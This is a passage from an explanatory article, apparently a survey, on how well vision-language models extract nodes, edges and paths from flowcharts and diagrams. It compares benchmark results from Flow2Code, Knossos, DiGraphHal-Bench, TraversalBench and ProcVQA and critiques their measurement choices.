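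The task is to write the program shown in the chart. He and colleagues run the model's code against a set of tests, so the scoring doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. The scores below are the percentages of programs written by 2024 models that passed on the first attempt. "All tasks" is the average over all languages and problem sets, while the other two rows for each model cover 164 Python functions and 100 Python classes. A class contains several functions, so it is usually longer than a single function.

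| Model and task | Code chart | UML chart | Pseudocode chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all tasks | 75.43 | 71.18 | 63.05 |
| GPT-4o, Python functions | 82.93 | 79.27 | 85.37 |
| GPT-4o, Python classes | 47.00 | 43.00 | 9.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, all tasks | 80.48 | 75.56 | 70.98 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Python functions | 87.80 | 82.93 | 85.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Python classes | 70.00 | 60.00 | 44.00 |
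| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all tasks | 50.43 | 48.61 | 60.73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Python functions | 49.39 | 50.61 | 73.17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Python classes | 26.00 | 24.00 | 2.00 |

The code and UML charts give the cleaner comparison of drawing style, because the same software draws both from the same program. These three models scored between 2 and 5 points lower overall on the UML charts than on the code charts.

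Pseudocode charts have a larger effect, but they are drawn with Graphviz instead of Visustin and their labels no longer contain code. One label in a code chart is "a, b = b, a % b", which a model can copy into its answer. The pseudocode version describes the same step in words, and the model has to translate that back into code. To separate the two effects, the benchmark would need a fourth chart, with the original code labels drawn by Graphviz.

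Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 10 points higher on pseudocode charts than on code charts, but 10 of the 13 models tested scored lower. GPT-4o lost 12 points even though it had written the English labels itself. No ranking of the three styles holds for every model.

The effect of the drawing also depends heavily on the size of the task. On single Python functions, GPT-4o did slightly better with pseudocode charts than with code charts, but on classes its score fell from 47% with code charts to 9% with pseudocode charts. Switching from code to pseudocode charts raised Claude's score by 24 points on functions and lowered it by 24 on classes. An average over all tasks therefore hides most of this effect. Perhaps full sentences enlarge an already large picture until the text is hard to read, or perhaps the English leaves out details that matter more in a longer program.

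### Redrawing by hand

None of *Flow2Code*'s charts are hand-drawn. For *StarFlow*, Bechard, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated business workflows, drew them with Graphviz, rendered some in the workflow software's own interface, and had people redraw some on paper, on whiteboards or with digital tools. The models had to convert each picture into a structured description of the workflow. The main score, flow similarity, is 1 for a perfect match and falls as more changes are needed to correct the model's version.

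GPT-4o scored 0.786 over the whole test set, and a version of Qwen2.5-VL 7B that the researchers had trained on such workflows scored 0.957. These scores are a poor measure of how well the models read whiteboard drawings, because only 46 of the 2,699 test images were whiteboard drawings, while 1,000 came straight from Graphviz. A model that scored zero on every whiteboard drawing would lose less than 0.02 from its total.

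Some of the gain from training comes from learning the workflow software's internal names, as well as from reading drawings better. The answer has to use these names, such as "create_a_user" instead of "create_user", so a model that has never seen them can read the picture perfectly and still lose points.

### Complexity and style under separate controls

*FlowGen* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator that controls complexity and style separately. Its structural settings include the number of nodes, the number of edges per node and the share of edges without labels. It can also produce arrows that split into several branches or merge into one. In the login flowchart, for example, the lines from "Open account" and "Lock account" could merge before reaching "End", so a reader would have to work out that two edges share the last stretch of line. Another setting adds nested groups,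 such as a frame around "Enter password" and "Correct?".

The generator can then render the graph with Mermaid, Graphviz, PlantUML or Diagrams. It can also make the picture look like a poor scan by adding blur, distorted perspective and compression. nju-websoft's *FlowGen* page describes the published dataset, which has 11,520 training charts and 8,640 test charts.

A third-party summary of *FlowGen* gives F1 scores, in percent, for extracting every connection from a chart. A connection counts only if both nodes and the edge label are right:

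| Test charts | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen2.5-VL 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 38.4 | 43.2 | 20.4 |
| Medium | 16.2 | 13.7 | 6.2 |
| Hard | 12.0 | 9.7 | 2.9 |
| Hard scans | 20.5 | 21.6 | 9.0 |

The first three rows differ in structure, and more complex graphs are much harder. Node count, merged and split arrows, and nesting all change together across the difficulty levels, so the drop in scores can't be attributed to any one of them. All three models did better on the hardest scans than on the hardest graphs, which suggests that structure is the bigger obstacle. Measuring how much scanning itself lowers scores would require testing the same graphs with and without the scanning effects.

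GPT-4o's results on other datasets show that node count predicts difficulty poorly. By the same measure, it scored 88.2 on FlowVQA, whose charts average 19 nodes, and 53.9 on *FlowLearn*'s simulated charts, which have at most 10. Both sets were drawn with Mermaid, so the renderer can't explain the gap. FlowVQA's charts are mostly long chains, with about 1.1 edges per node, and their steps are in a sensible order. A model that linked each box to the one below it would often be right. *FlowLearn*'s random words and varied orientations make that strategy much less useful.

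The best evidence that the renderer matters comes from training. Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B on equal amounts of data, drawn either with Mermaid alone or with all four renderers, and then tested it on other datasets. CBD doesn't come from Mermaid, and hdBPMN contains hand-drawn diagrams of business processes. The scores are again F1 in percent:

| Test set | Before training | Trained on Mermaid only | Trained on four renderers |
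|---|---|---|---|
| FlowVQA (Mermaid) | 59.4 | 76.2 | 70.9 |
| *FlowLearn*, simulated (Mermaid) | 43.2 | 60.9 | 60.1 |
| CBD | 49.1 | 53.3 | 55.4 |
| hdBPMN | 16.6 | 17.0 | 18.3 |

Training on Mermaid alone raised the FlowVQA score by almost 17 points but the hand-drawn score by less than half a point, so part of what the model learned was evidently specific to Mermaid's drawings. More varied training data helped elsewhere, but only by 1 or 2 points, and hand-drawn diagrams remained very difficult either way. A large gain on a Mermaid benchmark after training on Mermaid charts is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better at reading flowcharts in general.

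Naming the renderer doesn't fully describe a diagram's style, because Graphviz alone offers several layouts. Its "dot" layout arranges nodes in layers and reduces edge crossings, while others spread the same graph out quite differently. *ViSR-KGC* (2026) cites an earlier finding that layout affects how well VLMs reason about a graph more than any other visual choice in drawing it. *When Vision Meets Graphs* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that benchmarks vary their rendering deliberately and report the settings so that others can compare results.

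*Seeing vs. Counting* varies how graphs are drawn the most. It draws them in five basic styles, applies ten kinds of visual damage, and also renders graphs as circuit boards, blueprints, transit maps and objects joined by cords on a desk. A program generates every picture from a known graph, so the answer key stays exact even when the picture no longer looks much like a flowchart.

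## Can models recover every box and arrow?

A set of questions checks only part of a diagram. In the copy of the login flowchart where only the "No" arrow from "Third attempt?" leads to the wrong box, there are 42 ordered pairs of different boxes. If a benchmark asked, for every pair, whether an arrow goes directly from the first box to the second, a model with this error would get 40 questions right, or 95%. If the benchmark asked only ten of these questions at random, about as many as FlowVQA has per chart, the model would get a perfect score 58% of the time.

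In graph extraction, the model has to write out every node and edge, so a wrong arrow always lowers its score. Guessing also helps less than on yes/no questions, because the model has to name both ends of each arrow. For these reasons, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Knossos and Ariadne* for testing complete extraction. They add that many questions about structure become simpler once the whole graph is available as text. Ye and colleagues' test of GPT-4o with correct text versions of flowcharts supports this claim for topological questions.

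Testing extraction doesn't replace asking questions about the diagram, because a model could copy the login flowchart perfectly and still give Maria bad advice after her second wrong password. GPT-4o made mistakes on flow referential questions even when it had the correct text.

Complete answer keys also take a long time to make. In *ChartArena*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) had people correct drafts written by models for a benchmark of 2,400 charts and diagrams. The 300 flowcharts took an average of 46 minutes each to annotate and another 17 to review. At that rate, one person working eight hours a day, with weekends off, would need about ten years to annotate and review 19,200 diagrams.

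### How Knossos works

Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by generating their benchmark, Knossos, with a program. It has 19,200 diagrams in six domains: food webs, computer networks, workflows, natural processes, circuits and map routes. They set aside 1,200 for testing, 200 from each domain, and kept 18,000 for training. The average diagram has about 13 nodes and 23 edges.

The program first picks a domain, a difficulty level and a template, such as parallel lanes for a workflow. It chooses nodes from a vocabulary of 310 labels and joins them by rules that suit the domain. In a food web, for instance, most arrows run between neighbouring levels, such as plants and the animals that eat them. The program then places the nodes on the page, routes the lines and draws the picture. The picture and the answer key come from the same stored list of nodes and edges, so the key is exact.

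A picture can be unreadable even when its answer key is exact, for example when two lines run too close together to tell apart. People inspected early samples from each domain, and GPT-4o then screened the finished pictures for clarity, rejecting 23 of 19,223. Guo and colleagues give no human score for the test set, so it's unclear how close to 100 a careful person would get.

The scoring matches the nodes in a model's answer to the true ones, then compares the edges. An edge is correct only if both ends and the direction are right. A line with no arrowheads, or with one at each end, counts as two edges, one in each direction.

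### Scores for nodes and edges

The models in this table wrote out each diagram in a single answer. All scores are F1 in percent:

| Knossos test set | GPT-4o (2024) | Claude Opus 5 (2026) | GPT-5.6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes, average | 96.6 | 97.4 | 96.8 |
| Edges, average | 41.2 | 70.4 | 81.1 |
| Edges, food webs | 16.8 | 54.7 | 61.9 |
| Edges, networks | 43.3 | 51.1 | 91.0 |
| Edges, workflows | 46.8 | 85.6 | 80.5 |
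| Edges, natural processes | 43.1 | 96.5 | 89.6 |
| Edges, circuits | 30.5 | 56.9 | 77.0 |
| Edges, map routes | 67.0 | 77.5 | 86.6 |

GPT-4o found and read the nodes in these clean drawings almost as well as the 2026 models. Nearly all the progress since then has been on edges, where GPT-5.6 scored about twice as high as GPT-4o. The gap between node and edge scores, which was already wide on *FlowLearn*, has narrowed a lot but not closed.

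Food webs show most clearly that the remaining difficulty is with the lines. GPT-5.6 had a node F1 of 99.9 on them but an edge F1 of only 61.9. Guo and colleagues also gave it the correct nodes and edges for 120 diagrams and asked it to mark five points along each line. Its points were off by an average of 17.5 pixels on food webs and 20.2 on circuits, the two domains where its edge scores were lowest, compared with 7 or 8 in the other domains. Some of its edge errors on circuits may come from misread nodes, because its node F1 there was only 88.9.

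Claude Opus 5 did better than GPT-5.6 on workflows and natural processes but 40 points worse on networks. The scoring rule may partly explain the gap. Most network links have no arrowheads, so each counts as two edges. A model that found every link but listed each in only one direction would have perfect precision and 50% recall, for an F1 of 67. The instructions did tell the models to list both directions, and Opus 5 scored below 67, so this could explain only some of its errors. Separate precision and recall scores would help show whether this happened, but Guo and colleagues report only F1 for Knossos.

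GPT-5.6 seems to have little trouble with line styles. In natural processes, circuits and map routes, a legend assigns meanings to different line styles. GPT-5.6's average edge F1 over these three domains is 84.4, and it falls only to 84.0 when an edge must also have the right type. The same requirement lowers GPT-4o's average from 46.9 to 41.7.

Difficulty matters much more, with GPT-5.6's edge F1 falling from 94.4 on simple diagrams to 84.9 on medium ones and 76.8 on difficult ones. A simple workflow has 8 or 9 nodes and 10 or 11 edges, while a difficult one has 20 nodes and around 30 edges. Difficult diagrams also tend to have longer lines and more crossings, and in food webs the labels and arrows are smaller, so the drop can't be attributed to the number of edges alone.

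### Listing the nodes first

Ariadne, the extraction method that Guo and colleagues propose, works in stages. A model first lists every node with its label and position. A program then divides this list into groups of about three. For each group, the model receives the picture again, along with the full node list, and lists only the edges that leave the nodes in that group. The program then merges the edge lists.

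The login flowchart would need three edge requests after the node list:

1. "Start", "Enter password" and "Correct?", which have four outgoing edges
2. "Open account", "Third attempt?" and "Lock account", which have another four
3. "End", which has none

Each edge leaves exactly one node, so grouping edges by the node they leave puts each edge in exactly one group. If the node list is complete, this split can't omit an edge or count it twice.

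Guo and colleagues tested both approaches on GPT-5.6 and on Qwen3-VL 8B, a small open model, before and after training it on Knossos:

| Edge F1 (%) | One answer | In stages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B, untrained | 46.1 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, trained on Knossos | 80.0 | 91.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 81.1 | 77.1 |

Most of the small model's improvement came from training, which added 33.9 points with a single answer. Staging added another 11.6 points. Node F1 barely changed with staging (97.1 to 97.8), so that gain came from the edges.

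Their explanation is that long answers invite mistakes. Suppose the chance of an error rises by at least α with each further edge in an answer. If a diagram has m edges, split into groups of m₁, m₂ and so on, then starting afresh for each group reduces the expected number of errors by at least

(α / 2) × (m² − m₁² − m₂² − …)

For the login flowchart, this is (α / 2) × (64 − 16 − 16) = 16α. The 16 comes from the four edges in the second group, which each move four places closer to the start of an answer. Under this formula, larger diagrams should benefit more from staging. But the rising error rate is an assumption based on studies of other long answers. The published comparison also doesn't break down the effect of staging by diagram size.

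Part of the gain could also come from extra training. Each diagram yields about five edge requests, so the edge model took 5,960 steps to go through its training data once. One pass through 18,000 whole diagrams takes 1,125 steps at the same batch size.

Listing nodes before edges can help even when the edges aren't split up. Peng and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters to write flowcharts as Mermaid code and varied only the order of the code. The model scored 51.0 when all nodes came first, 48.0 when nodes and edges were mixed, and 46.7 when edges came first. Node-first order can't explain Ariadne's advantage over a single answer, because the single answers in Knossos also began with a node list.

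It is less clear why staging made GPT-5.6 worse. Guo and colleagues suggest that a frontier model may already have enough capacity to handle nodes and edges together. That would explain why staging didn't help, but not why it lowered the model's score by 4 points. One possibility, apparently untested, is that separate requests prevent the model from checking its edges against one another. In a single answer, it can use the edges it has already listed to avoid assigning the same line to two neighbouring boxes.

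Staging also costs more. On a sample of 30 diagrams, GPT-5.6 needed an average of 5.2 requests per diagram instead of one, and the price rose from about 5 cents to 15.

### Real diagrams

The trained model scored 91.6 on diagrams with the same vocabulary and templates as its training data. For a harder test, the researchers used TopoBench-180, from *TopoAgent* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Its diagrams come from AI2D, web searches, Wikipedia, scientific papers and a small internal collection. It has 54 web-style diagrams, such as food webs, whose relations are mostly arrows, and 126 network-style diagrams, whose links mostly run both ways or have no direction.

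These diagrams are real but unusually clean. The team started with more than 6,000 images. GPT-4o rejected hand-drawn sketches, unclear pictures and diagrams that it judged too simple or too complex, and two annotators then cut the remaining 741 to 180. GPT-4o also drafted the answer key, and people corrected it. Any mistakes they missed would tend to favor GPT-4o, but its low scores suggest the effect isn't large.

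The Knossos team could use 162 of the 180 diagrams, including all 54 web-style ones:

| Edge F1 (%) | Web-style | Network-style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.8 | 54.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 80.3 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, untrained, one answer | 44.1 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, trained, in stages | 68.6 | 53.2 |

The trained small model beat GPT-5.6 by 10.5 points on Knossos but trailed it by 11.7 and 15.5 points here. Training still helped a lot on web-style diagrams but added only 3.4 points on network-style ones. As with the models trained on Mermaid charts, much of the gain was specific to the style of the training data.

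Real diagrams can be easier than generated ones. GPT-5.6 scored 18 points higher on the real web-style diagrams than on the generated Knossos food webs. The real diagrams are somewhat smaller, averaging 10 nodes and 14 edges, and many come from AI2D, which has been public since 2016 and may be in current models' training data.

To find out what held the trained model back, Guo and colleagues kept its edge stage fixed and changed only the node list:

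| Source of the node list | Node F1 (%) | Edge F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B, trained on Knossos | 85.8 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 92.0 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, untrained | 92.2 | 67.3 |
| Correct list | 100.0 | 78.2 |

Training on Knossos made the model worse at finding nodes in real diagrams. When a model misses a node, it also loses every edge that touches it. If it overlooks "Correct?" in the login flowchart, it finds 6 of the 7 nodes, for a node F1 of 0.92. But it also loses three edges, so its edge F1 can't exceed 0.77, even if it reads every other edge correctly.

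With a correct list, edge F1 rose by 17 points, but only to 78.2. GPT-5.6 averaged 74.5 across the two kinds of diagram without such a list.

Splitting the task into stages had looked more useful with an older model. TopoAgent, the method in the earlier paper, uses GPT-4o without further training. It describes the picture region by region, identifies the type of diagram, lists the nodes, finds the edges leaving each node in turn and checks the result for consistency. On the full TopoBench-180, it raised GPT-4o's edge F1 from 32.8 to 45.8 on web-style diagrams and from 53.5 to 58.1 on network-style ones. Without the node-by-node step, it scored 39.4 on web-style diagrams and 49.3 on network-style ones, where GPT-4o did better on its own.

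The consistency check also contributed, but it relies on assumptions about the diagrams instead of rechecking the image. It requires the graph to be connected, so if a diagram had two separate parts, the check could remove edges that the model had identified correctly.

### Is arrow direction still a problem?

Guo and colleagues conclude from Knossos that direction is "no longer a major bottleneck for current models". Their evidence is a comparison of map routes, for which GPT-5.6 had these scores:

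| Lines in the diagram | Diagrams | Edge F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One-way | 132 | 86.7 |
| Two-way | 37 | 86.7 |
| Mixed | 31 | 86.2 |

If GPT-5.6 often reversed arrows, it should do worse on the one-way diagrams, because reversing a two-way line changes nothing. The equal scores are therefore some evidence against frequent reversals, but the groups are small. If scores varied between diagrams with a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between the first two groups would have a standard error of almost 3 points, so a real gap of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. Map routes are also the smallest diagrams in Knossos, averaging 9 nodes. A more direct test would count the edges that join the right nodes in the wrong direction, in all six domains.

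*Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo, 2026) tests models on pairs of UML class diagrams, which show how parts of a program relate. The diagrams in each pair have the same names and layout, but one arrow is reversed. For example, "Elephant" inherits from "Mammal" in one diagram, and the relation is reversed in the other. The models must say whether a given relation holds.

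GPT-5.4 was right 90.7% of the time on the sensible diagrams and 91.1% on the reversed ones. With three classes and every arrow reversed, it scored 86.1%. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 98.0%, 88.0% and 65.4% on the same three tests. Reversing the single arrow lowered the scores of eight open models by an average of 33.5 points. The finding seems to hold for a strong model reading a simple diagram, but not for small models, or even for a strong model when the diagram is slightly more complicated. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, was close to chance on edge direction in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*.

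Layout can also make directions harder to read. *Benchmarking and Evaluating VLMs for Software Architecture Diagram Understanding* (2026) includes a study of questions that models had failed, sorted by arrow type. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 40% on questions with arrows pointing in directions other than right. Overlapping arrows were harder still. The scores are low partly because the sample consists of failures, and the models named in the study are mostly small.

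### Copying a whole diagram without a mistake

A model can have a high average F1 and still copy very few flowcharts perfectly. Seed2.0 Pro scored 58.3 on ChartArena's real flowcharts, which include printed and hand-drawn ones, when it wrote Mermaid code. This score combines nodes and edges and tolerates small differences in wording. The model got only 12 of the 300 flowcharts (4%) right under the benchmark's exact-match measure. Text may have caused some of the failures, since one English flowchart in this set has an answer key of more than 1,000 characters.

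The output format also affects the score. Seed2.0 Pro scored 62.0 when it wrote the graph in Cytoscape format but 33.8 in PlantUML, whose commands are poorly suited to loops and to graphs with several starting points. A low extraction score can therefore reflect trouble writing the graph down as well as trouble reading it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on these flowcharts, scoring 65.6 on the English ones and 63.1 on the Chinese ones. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 58.1 and 35.3. Its large drop is probably due partly to difficulty reading Chinese text. The Chinese flowcharts are also somewhat larger, but Gemini's small drop suggests that size isn't the main reason.

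*Seeing vs. Counting* reports how often a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, copies large grids of labelled points exactly. Copying these grids is easier than copying a flowchart, because the lines join only neighbouring points and have no direction. In a single reading, the model missed 2.8% of horizontal lines and 0.8% of vertical ones. A 10 by 10 grid with 85% of its possible lines has about 76 of each, so even these low rates mean two or three missing lines per drawing.

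When the model read the same picture twice, with close-ups to settle any disagreements, it copied 57 of 96 grids exactly. When the second reading used a rotated copy, the number rose to 86. Both procedures included the close-ups, so the improvement came from the rotation. The model tends to miss the same lines each time it sees the same view, so a second reading of that view often repeats the mistakes of the first.

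## Can models follow a path of several steps?

A path question usually gives credit only if the model gets a whole chain of arrows right, whereas edge F1 gives credit for each correct arrow. In the login flowchart, the shortest path from "Start" to "Lock account" has four arrows and passes through "Enter password", "Correct?" and "Third attempt?". If a model reads each arrow correctly with probability 0.8, independently, it gets all four right with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%. Going round the loop once makes the path seven arrows long and lowers the probability to 21%.

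### Why the simple calculation can be wrong

Errors aren't really independent, so a path can be easier or harder than the calculation implies. If the model in the earlier example always copies the login flowchart with the same single mistake, in the "No" arrow from "Third attempt?", it will always get the four-arrow path right, because that path doesn't use the bad arrow, and always get the seven-arrow path wrong. With independent errors at a rate of one arrow in eight, it would get the four-arrow path right 59% of the time and the seven-arrow path 39%.

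Errors also cluster in difficult charts. A model that reads every arrow correctly in half of its charts and 60% of the arrows in the other half averages 80% per arrow. It would follow (1 + 0.6⁴)/2, or 56%, of four-arrow paths correctly, compared with 0.8⁴, or 41%, if its errors were spread evenly across charts.

A model could also read each arrow correctly on its own and still fail to follow a path of several arrows. A low path score doesn't prove this, because a model that can't tell which way an arrow points can't follow a path either. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* tested small open models and found high accuracy on whether two nodes are joined, but near-chance accuracy on both arrow direction and paths of several arrows.

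### Following a single line

*TraversalBench* (Petrova, Chen and Soljačić, 2026) tests the simplest version of the task, with no boxes or decisions. Models see a single line drawn through a series of colored markers and have to list the markers in order. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 94.9% of the markers right and listed 82.3% of the paths without a mistake. If its errors were independent, it would get only 62% of nine-marker paths fully right. Claude Opus 4.6 got 46.5% of the markers and 12.8% of the paths right, compared with about 0.1% of nine-marker paths if its errors were independent.

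Accuracy stays fairly steady until the line first crosses itself, then drops sharply at the crossing. A model that takes the wrong branch there is likely to get many of the later markers wrong too, which partly explains why errors cluster in the same drawing.

Lines don't have to cross to cause trouble. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, drew a spiral with eight colored dots along it and wound it more or less tightly, without changing its length. A model had to list all eight dots in order:

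| Full sequence right (%) | Loosely wound | Tightly wound |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0 | 48.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.7 | 20.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3 | 8.7 |

GPT-5.4 scored 20.3%, which is what it would score if it got each dot right 82% of the time and its errors were independent. A moderate error rate per step is therefore enough to make most sequences wrong. As the spiral got tighter, most of the models increasingly jumped to a dot on the next turn outward. Doubling the image resolution did not help substantially. On drawings of separate wires that never cross, jumps to a nearby wire accounted for 40–54% of each model's errors.

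Flowcharts are easier than spirals in one respect, because each box has a label from which the model can start again, while a spiral has only dots. The results are most relevant to charts whose arrows run side by side over long distances. Such arrows may be one reason GPT-5.6's edge scores on Knossos were lowest for food webs.

Giving a model more time to reason has mixed effects. On a set of hard drawings, Petrova and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 got 47.3% of paths fully right without reasoning, while GPT-5.4 Pro got 57.5% using an average of 2,334 reasoning tokens. GPT-5.4 Pro returned an answer for only 60.4% of the drawings, but 95.2% of those answers were right. The drawings it failed to answer may have been the hardest, so a larger reasoning budget wouldn't necessarily raise its overall score close to 95%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse when it reasoned more.

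### Filling in the missing steps

*DiGraphHal-Bench*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, tests path following on flowcharts. It has about 69,000 test questions, split almost equally between charts drawn with Mermaid and charts drawn with Graphviz. Its twelve tasks fall into four groups:

- **Structural (two tasks):** copying a chart, and filling in the hidden part of a path
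- **Visual (five tasks):** picking out unusual arrows, comparing two charts, locating elements, placing part of a chart within the whole, and recognising colors, shapes and line styles
- **Semantic (two tasks):** path questions in ordinary language, first with the chart's own labels and then with paraphrases of them
- **Comprehensive (three tasks):** questions that combine paths with colors or line styles, in three kinds of wording

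To make a masked path question, a program walks along the arrows at random and hides part of the route. It then searches the graph for every way to fill the gap and keeps the question only if there are three or fewer. GPT-4o later reworded some of these questions in everyday language, but the answers still come from the graph.

A masked question about the login flowchart could be "Start → {} → Lock account", where the braces hide everything in between. A simple path never visits the same node twice, so the only simple answer is:

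Start → Enter password → Correct? → [No] → Third attempt? → [Yes] → Lock account

A cyclic path must go round a loop, but not the same loop twice. The cyclic answer to the same question returns from "Third attempt?" to "Enter password" once and then continues to "Lock account". Each question in the benchmark specifies a simple or a cyclic path, so a model that gives the simple path instead of the cyclic one is wrong even though it has read the arrows correctly.

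In another version of the task, the question has a separate blank for each hidden node and edge label, which reveals how long the missing part is. In the login example, the blanks would also reveal whether the path includes the loop.

GPT-4o scored 86.95 on copying charts but only 39.74 on masked paths. GPT-5 scored 93.41 and 83.50. The copying score includes nodes, which are easier to read, so the table below compares paths with edges alone. All scores are F1 in percent, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier:

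| *DiGraphHal-Bench* task | GPT-4o | Claude 4.5 | o3 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing all edges of a full chart | 86.73 | 94.09 | 93.32 | 94.39 | 96.83 |
| Simple path, pattern hidden | 45.56 | 68.21 | 90.43 | 93.16 | 91.00 |
| Simple path, pattern shown | 57.41 | 69.61 | 91.40 | 93.90 | 92.64 |
| Cyclic path, pattern hidden | 20.91 | 20.76 | 63.68 | 70.20 | 76.09 |
| Cyclic path, pattern shown | 25.02 | 28.76 | 73.95 | 84.51 | 83.43 |
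| Shortest path | 49.79 | 48.81 | 81.53 | 75.72 | 77.04 |

Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 listed edges about equally well, but their scores differed by 25 points on simple paths and almost 50 on cyclic ones. Compounding errors can't explain these gaps, because nearly equal edge scores should lead to similar path scores.

A rough calculation for GPT-4o suggests the same. If F1 were the probability of reading an arrow correctly, GPT-4o's scores for edges and for simple paths with the pattern hidden would fit paths of between five and six arrows, while GPT-5's scores on the same questions would fit paths of barely more than one. Either GPT-4o loses a lot of accuracy for reasons other than misread arrows, or GPT-5 avoids most of the expected compounding of errors, perhaps because its errors cluster or because it checks its route as it goes. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 reason at length before answering and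 GPT-4o doesn't, which might explain much of the difference.

### Loops and shortest paths

Every model in the table did worse on cyclic paths than on simple ones. Loops may be confusing, since the model has to return to a box and leave it by a different arrow. But a cyclic path also tends to be longer, as in the login example, where it has seven arrows instead of four. Separating the two causes would require comparing simple and cyclic paths of the same length.

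Showing GPT-5 the pattern raised its score by 14 points on cyclic paths but by less than 1 point on simple ones. Some of its trouble with loops therefore seems to come from deciding which route to take, since seeing the pattern doesn't make the arrows easier to read.

Cyclic questions make up 18% of the masked path questions but count for 40% of the published score, because that score is a plain average of the five path tasks. Weighting by the number of questions instead would raise GPT-4o's score from 39.74 to about 46, but GPT-5's by less than 2 points.

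On shortest paths, o3 had an F1 of 81.53 but a "contextual accuracy" of only 59.24. These measure different parts of the answer. For F1, the model's path counts as a match if it contains the correct missing steps in the right order. Contextual accuracy also requires the rest of the path to agree with what the question gave. Suppose the question is "Start → {} → Open account → End", and a model answers:

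Start → Enter password → Correct? → [Yes] → Open account → Lock account → End

The model fills in the missing steps correctly, so its answer gets full credit for F1. But it also adds "Lock account" to a part of the path that the question already gave, so the answer fails the contextual check.

*DiGraphHal-Bench* attributes the gap between F1 and contextual accuracy to models inventing steps next to the hidden part. This can't happen on every task, because GPT-5's two scores differ by less than a point on simple paths but by 31 points on shortest paths. The expected form of the answer may be part of the problem. Training Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a small open model, on the structural tasks raised its shortest-path F1 from 28.78 and its contextual accuracy from 8.00 to about 56 each. Contextual accuracy, the stricter measure, is more useful for someone following instructions, since an invented step does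 harm wherever it appears.

Models were also better at continuing a path forwards than at working out what came before a given step. FlowVQA's flow referential questions include both directions, so their combined score can't show such a difference. Scores on shortest paths were lower for charts that run from bottom to top or from right to left than for charts in the usual directions. Petrova and colleagues likewise found that models generally did worse on lines running from right to left, with the number of markers and rows balanced.

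### Difficult arrows and cropped charts

GPT-5 scored only 53.34 on the task of finding long, reversed and crossing arrows in a chart, which doesn't measure how many of those arrows it can read. The model must list every arrow that spans at least a third of the picture's height or width, every arrow that runs against the main direction, or every pair of arrows that cross. In the login flowchart, the arrow from "Third attempt?" back up to "Enter password" would be reversed and probably long.

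The average also combines very different scores for the three kinds. GPT-5's F1 was 68.15 for long arrows and 68.45 for reversed ones, but only 14.13 for crossing pairs when both arrows had to be right. With partial credit, its score for crossings rose to 32.72. The crossing score comes from only 160 questions, but it is consistent with the sharp drop at crossings in the tests with single lines.

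Some mistakes on this task come from misjudging length, not from failing to follow arrows. In one published example, Gemini 2.5 lost credit for listing an arrow that was in the chart but was shorter than a third of the picture's height.

Cropping a chart caused more extra arrows than missing ones. When the models saw only part of a chart and had to list the arrows that were fully visible, their precision usually fell much more than their recall:

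| Edges (%) | Precision, full | Precision, cropped | Recall, full | Recall, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.58 | 71.30 | 86.18 | 83.30 |
| Claude 4.5 | 94.43 | 74.80 | 93.99 | 88.97 |
| GPT-5 | 94.13 | 91.32 | 94.77 | 96.63 |

The crops deliberately include pieces of boxes and arrows around the part that the question is about. For example, a crop of the login flowchart might show "Start", "Enter password", "Correct?" and "Open account" in full, with three complete arrows and three more that run off the edge of the picture. A model that lists the complete arrows and guesses where the others lead has a recall of 100% but a precision of only 50%. The model has little reason to miss the complete arrows, since they are still visible, but each cut-off arrow may lead the model to add a connection.

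Some of the extra arrows exist in the full chart, however. If a model correctly guesses that the cut-off "No" arrow leads to "Third attempt?", the guess still counts as an error because the arrow isn't fully visible. Only a wrong guess would mislead a user who has photographed half of a wall chart, but right and wrong guesses lower precision equally.

### Paths with numbers on them

In some process charts, the arrows are labelled with counts, and the answer is a sum over several paths. *ProcVQA* (Zinat, Abrar and colleagues, 2025) uses 118 such charts made from real records of events, including basketball plays and the movement of patients through a hospital. An arrow marked 24 means 24 of the recorded sequences included that step.

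Of the charts, 38 are sets of straight sequences, 34 are trees and 46 are graphs. Branches can rejoin in the graphs but not in the trees, where no node has more than one arrow leading into it. None of the graphs has a loop, so *ProcVQA* doesn't test the cyclic paths that were so difficult in *DiGraphHal-Bench*. All the charts share the same visual style, and each is rated low, medium or high in density based on how many nodes and edges it has.

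Experts wrote 144 questions. The 67 single-step ones ask for one value, such as how often one event followed another. The 77 multi-step ones include 54 that require adding values and 23 that the chart can't answer, for which the right response is "indeterminate". Models also had to extract all the data from each chart. The tests ran between February and April 2025. The extraction columns give the percentage of the data that each model recovered, and the last two give its accuracy on the questions:

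| Model | Extraction, low density | Extraction, high density | Single-step | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 99.43 | 91.08 | 95.52 | 76.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.60 | 91.15 | 94.03 | 63.64 |
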